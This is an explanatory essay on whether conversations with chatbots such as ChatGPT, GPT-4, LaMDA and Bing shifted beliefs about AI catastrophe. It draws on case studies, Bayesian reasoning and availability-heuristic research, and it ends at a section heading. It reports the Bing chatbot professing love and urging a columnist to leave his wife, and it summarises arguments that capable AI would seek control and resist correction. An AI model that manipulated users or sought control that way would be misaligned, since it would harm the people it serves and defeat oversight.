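# Vividness, fluency and anthropomorphism in changed beliefs about AI risk after conversations with GPT-4

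## The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 and the claim that talking to them changed minds

In late 2022 and 2023, several well-known artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and some government officials became much more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Their alarm grew soon after they had used, or watched others use, a new generation of chatbots, above all ChatGPT and GPT-4. The arguments for the danger had been in books and papers for years, and at least some of the people who changed their minds had read them. One psychological explanation for the timing is that talking with a fluent machine moves people in ways that reading about a risk does not. This may be because the conversation is vivid, because well-written prose seems intelligent, or because people sense a mind behind the words, which is a form of anthropomorphism (ascribing human traits to something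 that is not human).

### The models and their dates

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. OpenAI, the American company that built the GPT series, describes two stages of training in its announcement of GPT-4. In the first, the program learns to predict the next word in a document. It can then continue almost any text, but it may answer a question in ways the person asking did not want. The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the program more likely to give replies that people prefer. OpenAI says that most of the model's ability comes from the first stage and that the second did not raise its exam scores.

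A chatbot lets people use such a model through conversation. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and the company used the rankings to build a scoring program and tuned the chatbot to score well. ChatGPT's patient, responsive manner and its willingness to admit mistakes therefore came largely from people acting out a helpful assistant. Users encounter this manner together with the model's underlying ability and can't easily tell how much each contributes to their impression. At the launch, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

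OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). It was free to use. The underlying model belonged to a series that had finished training early that year, and an ancestor, GPT-3, dated from 2020. But ChatGPT was most people's first encounter with a capable language model they could talk to. The alarm followed the release of this conversational product more closely than that of GPT-3, which gives the psychological explanation some initial plausibility.

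Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). It opened a limited preview with a waiting list and described the model only as more powerful than ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. The same day, according to GeekWire, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. People who describe startling conversations with Bing in February 2023 were therefore talking to GPT-4, though they may not have known it.

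GPT-4 was clearly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Yet OpenAI wrote that the difference could be "subtle" in casual conversation and appeared once a task became complex enough. This complicates the simple explanation that casual conversation changed people's minds, because GPT-4 should then have added little to the effect of ChatGPT. If GPT-4 did add a lot, hard tasks and published exam results are better explanations than how the conversations felt.

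### The written arguments and the public statements

The best-known book on the danger, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), came out eight years before ChatGPT. Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, and argued that a machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could likewise become too powerful for people to control. Bostrom devoted one chapter to whether doom is the default outcome and the next to the problem of control. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it enthusiastically, and complained that people kept misdescribing its ideas. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the related argument that engineers build machines to pursue fixed objectives but can seldom state those objectives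 completely and correctly, so a capable enough machine may pursue the wrong thing and resist correction.

Neither book depended on language models. The written case that language models in particular would keep improving came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts text. With enough data and training, the loss fell along a regular curve as the models grew:

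$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, which is a 5% improvement. The regularity of this improvement mattered more than its size. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to do better still.

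The curve in that paper forecasts a model's loss, and can't be used to predict its bar exam score. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. A careful reader of the paper in 2020 had good reason to expect better models, but much less reason to expect any particular skill by March 2023.

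Two public statements brought the worry into the news. On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures. It cites Bostrom's and Russell's books and a new paper on early experiments with GPT-4, and describes the systems as "digital minds". On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

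These statements are weak evidence that people changed their minds, because a signature doesn't show what the person believed a year earlier. Russell also signed the May statement, but he had published much the same concern in 2019. Evidence of change has to come from people who described their views before and after, such as Bengio, who had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, according to Time magazine.

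### The claim in four parts

The psychological explanation is usually put as a single thought, roughly that people talked to a chatbot and it scared them. It contains at least four assertions:

1. Conversation with a chatbot, or watching one at work, changed what people believed about AI.
2. It changed their beliefs more than the written arguments had.
3. It did so through vividness (the information was emotionally interesting, concrete and close at hand), through processing fluency (the text was easy to take in), or through mind attribution (people judged that the program had mental states).
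4. The change was therefore distorted, in that beliefs moved further than the evidence warranted.

A person could accept that conversation changed beliefs and reject everything else on the list. Even that claim needs evidence, because other events in the spring of 2023 could also have changed beliefs. Someone who used GPT-4 in March might have become worried in April because respected colleagues had signed a letter, or because newspapers had reported the model's exam results.

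Conversations with chatbots are hard to compare fairly with written arguments because the two give people different information. Bostrom argues in his book that a very capable machine would be dangerous, while an evening with ChatGPT shows that a fairly capable machine exists. Learning this might well change the views of someone who had already accepted Bostrom's argument. A cleaner test would compare people who used GPT-4 with people who read an accurate report of what it could do. Without such a test, conversation may seem more persuasive than text only because it gave people newer information.

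If the conversation did have the larger effect, the reason may be that it provided better evidence, rather than vividness, fluency or the sense of a mind. A user can choose the questions, including ones they know to be hard, and can follow up on a suspicious answer, while a company's demonstration shows what the company selected. A researcher who spends a week probing a model may therefore have better evidence than one who reads about it, and better evidence ought to change beliefs more.

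A vivid encounter can push someone past what the evidence supports, but it can also correct an earlier mistake by making them pay attention to something they had accepted in principle and then ignored. Showing that vividness changed someone's mind is therefore not enough to show that it distorted their judgment.

### Three beliefs that could change

"Worried about AI" covers several beliefs, and the chatbots were more relevant to some than to others. These include beliefs about what AI systems can do now, how soon AI will match people across most intellectual work, and how likely a catastrophe is. The last gets the most news coverage.

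A conversation with a chatbot gives direct evidence about its capability, though imperfect evidence if its fluency hides weak reasoning. It gives less direct evidence about timing, which comes from comparing this year's model with the last one. It gives almost no evidence about catastrophe unless the person adds other premises, such as that nobody knows how to keep a much more capable system under control. Those premises came mostly from the written arguments.

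The researchers' statements fit this separation fairly well. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes Hinton telling an interviewer in May 2023, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. That is a belief about future capability, which Hinton described as very close. Bengio recalled a change in a belief about timing in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, where an estimate of decades to centuries for human-level AI had shrunk to between 5 and 20 years.

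Researchers who came to expect human-level AI sooner did not all reach the same view of its danger. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

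### Credence and Bayes' rule

To say that a belief moved too far, we need an account of how far it should have moved. The usual one comes from Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these degrees credences, so someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. A credence is a state of mind, which makes it different from a stated probability, the number a person gives in public. People may round that number, adjust it for effect or make it up when a journalist asks.

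Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a credence in a hypothesis $H$ on learning some evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose that in 2021 a researcher has a credence of 0.2 in $H$, the hypothesis that AI will match people at most intellectual work within 20 years. She thinks a chatbot that passes a bar exam is 60% likely to appear by early 2023 if $H$ is true and 15% likely if it is false. Picture 100 equally likely ways the world could be. $H$ is true in 20 of them, and 12 of those contain the chatbot. $H$ is false in the other 80, and 12 of those also contain it. When the chatbot appears, she rules out every world without it. $H$ is true in 12 of the remaining 24, so her credence should rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

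She should also think catastrophe more likely, even if she has learned nothing about danger. Say she has always put the chance of catastrophe within those 20 years at 10% if AI matches people in that time and at zero if it does not. Her overall figure was 2% before the chatbot and is 5% after it. An observer would see her stated probability more than double and might conclude that the chatbot had frightened her, when only her view of the timing had changed.

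A colleague who had studied the scaling laws might have expected the chatbot whether or not $H$ was true. If he thought it 50% likely even with $H$ false, then 40 of the 80 worlds survive instead of 12, and his credence rises only from 0.2 to about 0.23. Evidence changes a credence more when its likelihood differs more between the hypotheses, and for him the difference was small. This is why it matters what people had read and believed before November 2022.

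The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who shares the first researcher's two estimates about the chatbot but starts at 0.02 should end near 0.08, far below her 0.5, even though both have followed the rule. Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond consistency limits where a person may start.

The formula has no term for how striking the evidence felt. If conversation taught the first researcher only that the chatbot exists and passes the exam, she should end at 0.5 whether she spoke to it for a week or read one accurate paragraph about it. If she leaves the conversation at 0.8 having learned nothing else, her belief is distorted in the sense the psychological claim requires. It would also be distorted if she read the paragraph and stayed at 0.2.

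## Researchers and officials who said a chatbot changed their minds

People who changed their minds about AI around the time of ChatGPT had very different amounts of contact with chatbots. One engineer talked to the same program for hundreds of hours, a congressman typed a single request, and a senator may only have heard about a chatbot. They also changed different beliefs, and a couple of them became excited rather than worried. The psychological claim is about conversation and fear of catastrophe, so each case needs to be checked for both.

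### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio wrote the fullest account. He reviewed a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood its argument, but he had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He still thought that AI research was good for science and society, and that any threat to human survival was far in the future.

Some of his reasons were ordinary predictions. He thought human-level AI was so far off that it would probably work quite differently from existing programs, which made safeguards hard to design. He also found it hard to feel threatened when the programs in his own laboratory were so incompetent, but this was a poor reason, since Russell's warning concerned far more capable machines. It is also the kind of mistake the psychological explanation predicts, because his sense of threat depended on the machines he worked with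 and hardly at all on the argument he had read.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. He took them as a sign that the program was still far from "system 2" thinking, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning, which he had spent almost a decade trying to build into neural networks. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed. He thought the best programs now more or less passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, and he had not expected that at all. GPT-4 then brought visible progress on reasoning, although he thought its designers had probably changed little beyond adding computing power and more or better data.

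Bengio still thought such programs might lack some ingredient of deliberate reasoning, as he had argued in papers. But he had spent more than two years on a training method that might supply it. If scaling was closing part of the gap and his method might close the rest, human-level AI could not be as far off as he had assumed. He held his new estimate of 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence, and he based it partly on knowledge of his own research that he could not have learned from a chatbot.

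His view of the danger changed more slowly. During the winter and spring he noticed how little it took to turn a harmless chatbot to malicious ends, and how AutoGPT, a program built on top of a language model, turned a dialogue system into an agent that acted on the internet. He signed the pause letter and started reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. So written arguments did change his mind in 2023, once the chatbots had led him to believe that human-level AI might be near. He had set those arguments aside mainly because he thought it was far off.

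Bengio says that emotion played a part. He often thinks about his young grandchild, and some days he wishes he could dismiss the subject. But the bias he describes at most length had pushed him the other way. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, and he thinks this draws them towards reassuring arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a similar gap in himself between accepting the case for AI risk and feeling it. If Bengio is right about his earlier state of mind, his change of mind in 2023 was at least partly a correction. He also accepts that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

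### Geoffrey Hinton

For years, Geoffrey Hinton had used jokes as a test of understanding. He thought a program that could explain why a joke was funny must understand quite a lot, and he had been telling people that such programs were a long way off. Then he made up a joke and tried it on PaLM, Google's large language model, which explained it clearly. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*. He had previously "kind of ignored" the threat to human survival, but now thought it was significant.

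This was a better test than a casual chat because Hinton had chosen it beforehand and expected the program to fail. But it was a small test, and a program that can explain a joke won't necessarily surpass people. In Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he gave two further reasons to think AI might do so.

One of Hinton's arguments was that a model such as ChatGPT probably has a better way of learning than the brain does, because it stores far more knowledge in far fewer connections. He said the model has about a trillion connection strengths and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet the model holds thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. These figures are rough, and the comparison treats an artificial connection as equivalent to a biological one, which is open to question.

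Hinton's other reason was that copies of a neural network can share what they learn. An engineer can run the same network on 10,000 machines and give each copy different data. Each copy adjusts its connection strengths as it learns. Because all the copies have the same structure, an adjustment made by one fits the others, so they can pool what they have learned by exchanging the numbers. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher has to put knowledge into sentences that a student then works to absorb. Hinton estimated that machines can share trillions of bits a second and people only hundreds.

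People can follow this argument without talking to a chatbot. Any digital network can be copied exactly, which was as true in 1990 as in 2023. Hinton explained his delay on The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) by saying that the networks of 20 or 30 years ago were so primitive that worrying about them seemed silly. On that account, the performance of PaLM and GPT-4 made the old fact about copying relevant to him. Bengio's story is similar, in that evidence of capability gave new force to an argument that already existed or that anyone could have worked out.

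Hinton has not always given the same weight to these reasons. At a University of Toronto event, he presented the joke and the copying argument as separate moments of realisation, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. In 2025, he told The Diary Of A CEO that ChatGPT had changed things for the general population, but that his own view had changed because he realised what digital systems could share. A quotation on an undated page of notes, *Geoffrey Hinton*, traces that realisation to a research project at Google, where he was trying to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power, and saw what they would lose by not being digital. The notes are a weak source, but they are consistent with the 2025 interview.

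Hinton's fear of catastrophe also depended on a premise about control. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said at a conference in May 2023 that someone would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals. Such a system would find that gaining control helps with almost any other goal. Bostrom had made much the same argument in 2014. Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that others had recognised the risk 20 years earlier and that he had been slow to do so.

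No one can say how far his credence moved, because he had published no earlier figure. When Lazarus pressed him for a number in May 2023, he said he did not want to give one, then added that a person who understands very little about two alternatives should say 50%. By 2025 he often gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe people out, and called it "just gut". Someone who compared only these two figures would conclude that he had become less worried.

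### Douglas Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, became famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds could arise from physical processes. He had publicly criticised earlier GPT models. In a podcast interview released in June 2023, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought about AI with terror practically every day. He said machines might soon eclipse humanity, perhaps in five years or perhaps in 20, but he did not really know. He also said that programs like GPT-4 felt to him like something that deserved the word "I", a feeling he had never had with the automated voice at a pharmacy.

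Hofstadter had been afraid for years before what looks like a sudden conversion. In May 2014 he told about 20 Google engineers that he was terrified of what they were building. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, was there and published an account in 2019, so later events could not have influenced it. She wrote that the engineers found nothing frightening in what he described.

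Two earlier programs had shaken Hofstadter. In his 1979 book he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The other program, EMI, composed music in the style of dead composers. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano and felt deeply troubled. He later had a pianist play one of EMI's mazurkas and a real one by Chopin to an audience at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the faculty mistook the program's piece for Chopin's.

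Firsthand experience unsettled Hofstadter, but the experience that troubled him most before 2014 involved no conversation. At first he feared that creativity and emotion would turn out to be easy to mechanise, rather than that humans would go extinct. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 seem to have changed his estimate of how soon machines would overtake people and his willingness to say so in public. He continued to warn people against reading too much understanding into a program's prose.

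### Two Google employees and LaMDA

A year before GPT-4 was released, two men at Google had long conversations with the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), and neither became alarmed about human extinction.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language in autumn 2021, as Tiku (2022) reported for The Washington Post in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. When LaMDA brought up its own rights and personhood in a conversation about religion, he pursued the subject. He complained that one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics made robots into slaves, and LaMDA asked him whether a butler was a slave. He answered that butlers get paid, and it replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine took this as a sign that it was aware of its own needs. He said he concluded as a priest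 that LaMDA was a person, and only then tried to design experiments to prove it.

Blake Lemoine sent Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient (able to feel). They dismissed the claim, and he went public in June 2022 after Google put him on leave. He said in *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend the Machine*, a Newsweek profile, that by then he had talked to the program for hundreds of hours and formed a relationship with it.

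The transcript that Lemoine released weakens his case. He told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly will tend to agree. Tiku saw how much the questions mattered when she tried LaMDA herself. She asked whether it thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said she had never treated it like a person, so it thought she wanted a robot. That explanation also weakens the evidence from his own conversations, in which he did treat LaMDA like a person.

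Margaret Mitchell, a former head of AI ethics at Google, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program. This is about as close as these cases come to comparing talking with reading, since she read some of the same words without having had the conversation. But it is a poor comparison, because Mitchell had helped write a paper warning about this very illusion, and Lemoine was an ordained mystic who, in Tiku's view, may have been predisposed to believe. They might have disagreed just as much if she had talked to the chatbot and he had only read the document.

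Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had also organised Hofstadter's 2014 visit, was one of the executives who rejected Lemoine's claim, but LaMDA had impressed him too. In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (2022), he recalled that during exchanges with such models in 2021 he "felt the ground shift under [his] feet" and increasingly felt that he was talking to something intelligent.

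He supported that impression with a small test. He told LaMDA about three children in a playground. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion with a glance at Ramesh, Mateo squashes it, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA answered that Lucy might feel slighted. When asked why Ramesh might be pleased if he had tried to play with Lucy earlier, it replied that Lucy was learning that Mateo might not always be a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas argued that a program that answers such questions well has to represent what one child thinks about another child's thoughts. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he maintained more generally that statistics amount to understanding in any sense that an experiment could test.

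He found the playground exchange "exciting and encouraging". In his last message to colleagues, Lemoine called LaMDA a sweet kid who wanted to help the world. Both men came to see something like a mind in the program, but neither became afraid of it. To become alarmed, a person who attributes a mind to a chatbot must therefore also believe something about what that mind wants or could do.

### Kevin Roose and Bing

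Kevin Roose comes closest to the popular picture of someone frightened by a chatbot. In February 2023 Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the new Bing chatbot for about two hours. He asked it about the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of their personality that people hide. Its replies described hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

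He had tested several chatbots before, knew in some detail how they worked, and wrote that Sydney was not sentient, but the conversation still upset him. He said he no longer thought factual errors were the most important problem with chatbots. He now worried that they would learn to influence people, sometimes towards harmful acts.

Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the program well beyond ordinary use. But he also had good evidence that a large company had released a product whose behaviour it could not reliably predict. A reader of the transcript could learn that too. His sleepless night is harder to explain by that information alone, and the vividness of the conversation is the obvious candidate.

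### Biden, Murphy and Lieu

In March 2023, President Joe Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, introduced him to ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to the Wired profile *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. Biden had just given a medal to Bruce Springsteen, a New Jersey native, so he asked about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state of Delaware. Quartz reported that he and Prabhakar then had the chatbot explain the case as if to a first grader and draft a Supreme Court brief. Biden also saw an AI image of his dog behind the presidential desk.

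Biden showed no alarm in public after the session. When a reporter asked him on 4 April whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Roll Call, 2023). *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reports that he also met his council of science advisers that day to discuss the technology's risks and opportunities.

The evidence that Biden was worried comes from an aide, and Biden himself never said that talking to ChatGPT had changed his view of anything. After Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn, Fortune (2023) quoted Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, as saying Biden had been "impressed and alarmed". Reed mentioned fake pictures of Biden, bad poetry, and voice cloning, which could turn three seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation. He called voice cloning terrifying. Biden had also seen a *Mission: Impossible*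 film about a rogue AI, although Reed said the alarm came first. Most of these examples involve forgery, which a person can understand and fear without sensing a mind in the machine.

The evidence that a chatbot changed Senator Chris Murphy's mind is weaker still. On 26 March 2023 he posted that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. "Something is coming. We aren't ready," he added. AI researchers quickly corrected him, according to The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom*. The program had learned chemistry from text that its makers fed it, without anything resembling a decision to study. Melanie Mitchell, in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, supposed that Murphy had "obviously seen something that really disturbed him". But he did not say whether he had used ChatGPT or read the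 claim elsewhere, as the conservative blog Hot Air (2023) pointed out. He may have come to believe that ChatGPT taught itself without ever using a chatbot.

Murphy was still concerned two years later, but about a different problem. Perrigo (2025) reported in *TIME100 AI 2025* that by June 2025 Murphy was accusing the leading AI companies of a fraud on the public that could end in mass job loss and social upheaval.

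Representative Ted Lieu used ChatGPT briefly, to write the first paragraph of an article he published in The New York Times in January 2023. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, asked it for an attention-grabbing opening on why governments should regulate AI, and it produced a warning about unregulated AI. He wrote that AI "freaks" him out, and that he was surprised how well and how quickly the program had set out his views. He already held those views before he used the chatbot, which gave him a striking way to present them.

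### The limits of these accounts

People's memories of why they changed their minds are unreliable. In May 2023, for example, Hinton told Amanpour and Company that he had used PaLM "a year or two ago", but that same spring he told another interviewer that the joke test had happened a few months earlier. If the test took place in 2021 or early 2022, it came before ChatGPT and its effect took a long time to show. Accounts of Bengio's change of mind also differ. TIME described a "visceral" reaction, while Bengio said he hunted for mistakes first and was won over gradually. These accounts could both be true, but they suggest different causes.

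People can accurately remember what they thought and felt and still be wrong about what changed their minds. Hinton can report that the copying argument convinced him, but he can't know whether it would have done so if he hadn't seen PaLM explain a joke. Scientists may also prefer to remember an argument, just as journalists may prefer a good scene. The best records date from before the person had a public story to tell, so Mitchell's account of the 2014 meeting is more useful than most of the interviews from 2023.

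Selection is a bigger problem. Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers tried ChatGPT in its first months and 50 became much more worried. Journalists looking for dramatic changes of heart might interview six of them. If 500 had become much more worried, journalists might still interview six, and the coverage would look much the same. The interviews show that such changes happened, but not how common they were.

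Almost nobody wrote an article about trying a chatbot and not changing their mind. LeCun is a partial exception, since he revised his timing without becoming alarmed. These accounts also leave out people who became worried from reading alone, as some did long before capable chatbots existed. Without both groups, we can't tell whether conversation changes more minds than reading does.

### The cases and the four parts of the claim

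Lemoine, Agüera y Arcas and Roose all had long conversations with chatbots, and the conversations themselves seem to explain much of the change in their views. None of them reported a new fear of human extinction. Bengio and Hinton did come to fear a catastrophe, but they had been testing the programs more than chatting with them, and both relied on further arguments to connect the programs' capabilities to danger. In the table, "unclear" means that the accounts are inconclusive.

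| Person | Contact with AI programs | Did the contact change a belief? | More than written arguments had? | Sign of vividness, fluency or mind attribution? | Did the belief move too far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Tested ChatGPT, then saw GPT-4's progress | Yes: human-level AI much sooner | Yes, though later reading shaped his view of the danger | Some: he had not felt the danger before | Unclear |
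| Hinton | Tried a joke on PaLM; observed GPT-4 | Yes: machines may soon surpass people | Unclear: he later gave the copying argument as the cause | Some: he inferred understanding from a test | Unclear: no earlier figure |
| Hofstadter | Chess and music programs, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Yes: AI will overtake people sooner | Unclear | Yes: a feeling of an "I" | Unclear |
| Lemoine | Hundreds of hours with LaMDA | Yes: LaMDA is a person | Unclear | Yes: mind attribution | Probably |
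| Agüera y Arcas | Repeated exchanges with LaMDA and similar models | Yes: such models are intelligent | Unclear | Yes: mind attribution | Disputed |
| Roose | Two hours with Bing | Yes: manipulation matters more than errors | Probably | Yes: vividness | Unclear |
| Biden | Demonstration, fake images, voice cloning, briefings | Unclear: only an aide described alarm | Unclear | Some: fakes of himself and his dog | Unclear |
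| Murphy | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Yes: he wrote that ChatGPT "decided" to learn | He had the facts wrong, for unknown reasons |
| Lieu | One request to ChatGPT | No: he already held the view | No | Some: surprise at the quality of the prose | No sign of it |

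## Vividness and availability: how striking examples affect judgment

Psychologists have tested for decades whether striking information persuades better than dull information, and their experiments support the idea much less than most people would expect.

The usual definition of vividness comes from a 1980 book by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, quoted in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016). Information is vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to provoke mental images, and close to the person in time, space or the senses.

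A conversation with GPT-4 meets some of these criteria better than others. It is close, because the reply appears on the user's own screen within seconds. It is also concrete, because an answer to the user's own question is a specific example of what the program can do, whereas a curve of falling loss is abstract. But it is only text, and many experimenters make a message vivid by adding pictures or recordings. The emotional interest of a conversation can range from almost none, as in a request for a spreadsheet formula, to the high level of Kevin Roose's two hours with Bing.

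A conversation with GPT-4 makes vivid only what the program can do now. A catastrophe remains as abstract and distant as it was in Bostrom's book, unless the chatbot writes about one. If vividness made people think a catastrophe more likely, it must have done so indirectly, and the usual explanation is the availability heuristic.

### The availability heuristic

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

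In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask", and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

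Anyone can find the correct answer to that question by counting, which isn't possible with AI catastrophes. For events that seem unique, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people make up stories leading from the present to the event, and judge the event likely if a good story comes easily. They thought many readers would have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more probable after they had seen a film about one. They also mentioned the "temporary rise" in how likely an accident seems after someone passes an overturned car. These were illustrations and speculation, and the paper's experiments all concerned frequencies that could be checked.

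The availability heuristic can also lead people to underestimate risks. Tversky and Kahneman cited a study of flood plains, where managers seemed unable to imagine floods worse than those they had lived through. Similarly, availability may have kept credence in AI risk too low among researchers whose own programs, like Bengio's, were incompetent.

### How many examples, and how easily they come

The early experiments did not show whether people judged by how easily examples came to mind or by how many came to mind, because the two usually go together. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) separated them by asking 40 students to describe either six or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or the same numbers of occasions when they had not. Most people can easily think of eight or nine but struggle to get past ten, so being asked for 12 should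 give students more examples but make recall harder. The students then rated their own assertiveness on ten-point scales.

Students who listed 12 assertive acts rated their own assertiveness at 5.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who listed six, although they had recalled more examples. Among students who listed unassertive acts, those who listed 12 rated themselves as more assertive (6.2) than those who listed six (5.2). The students who listed 12 seem to have reasoned that examples so hard to find could not be typical. The result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it appeared again, more clearly, among 158 students. Similarly, Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) found that people who had to recall 12 childhood events were more likely to conclude that they had forgotten much of their childhood than people who had to recall four.

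The effect is unreliable, however. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) notes that participants sometimes judge by the number of examples rather than by how easily they came to mind, even though the experimenter chose that number.

The examples of capable AI that a user collects in a week with GPT-4 are evidence, but they may also come to mind more easily than their importance warrants. Only this extra ease could distort the user's estimate of AI risk. We can rarely tell from people's stories of changing their minds whether the number of examples or the ease of recalling them mattered more. An experimenter could test this by asking some users to describe two ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe and others to describe ten, then asking both groups how probable a catastrophe is. If ease matters more, the users who struggled to reach ten should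 give the lower probability.

### From a striking conversation to a belief in catastrophe

Availability can explain the alarm of 2023 only if striking conversations made powerful AI easier to imagine, and this in turn made a catastrophe easier to imagine. People must also have taken that ease as a sign that a catastrophe was likely.

The first of these steps is plausible, because someone who has watched a program pass exams and write working code can more easily picture a more capable one.

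Some experimental evidence supports the last step. *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* describes a study of 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought him more likely to win than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second study, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season raised their expectation of an invitation to a major bowl game, but did not affect their predictions of the team's season record. So imagining an event can change how likely people think it is, though not on every measure, and both studies used familiar events with few possible outcomes.

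The middle step is the weakest, because ChatGPT is patient and helpful, and an evening with it should make patient, helpful machines easier to imagine. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argued from a series of experiments that the effect of vividness depends on how favourable the available information is. If so, a pleasant chat should make people more hopeful about AI, as Agüera y Arcas was, and a menacing one like Roose's should make them more worried.

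A person who goes from a pleasant chat to fear of extinction needs a story about how things go wrong, which books and films provide but the chat seldom does. The *Mission: Impossible* film that Biden watched, with its rogue AI, would make a catastrophe easier to picture than a session with ChatGPT would.

### Experiments on vivid messages

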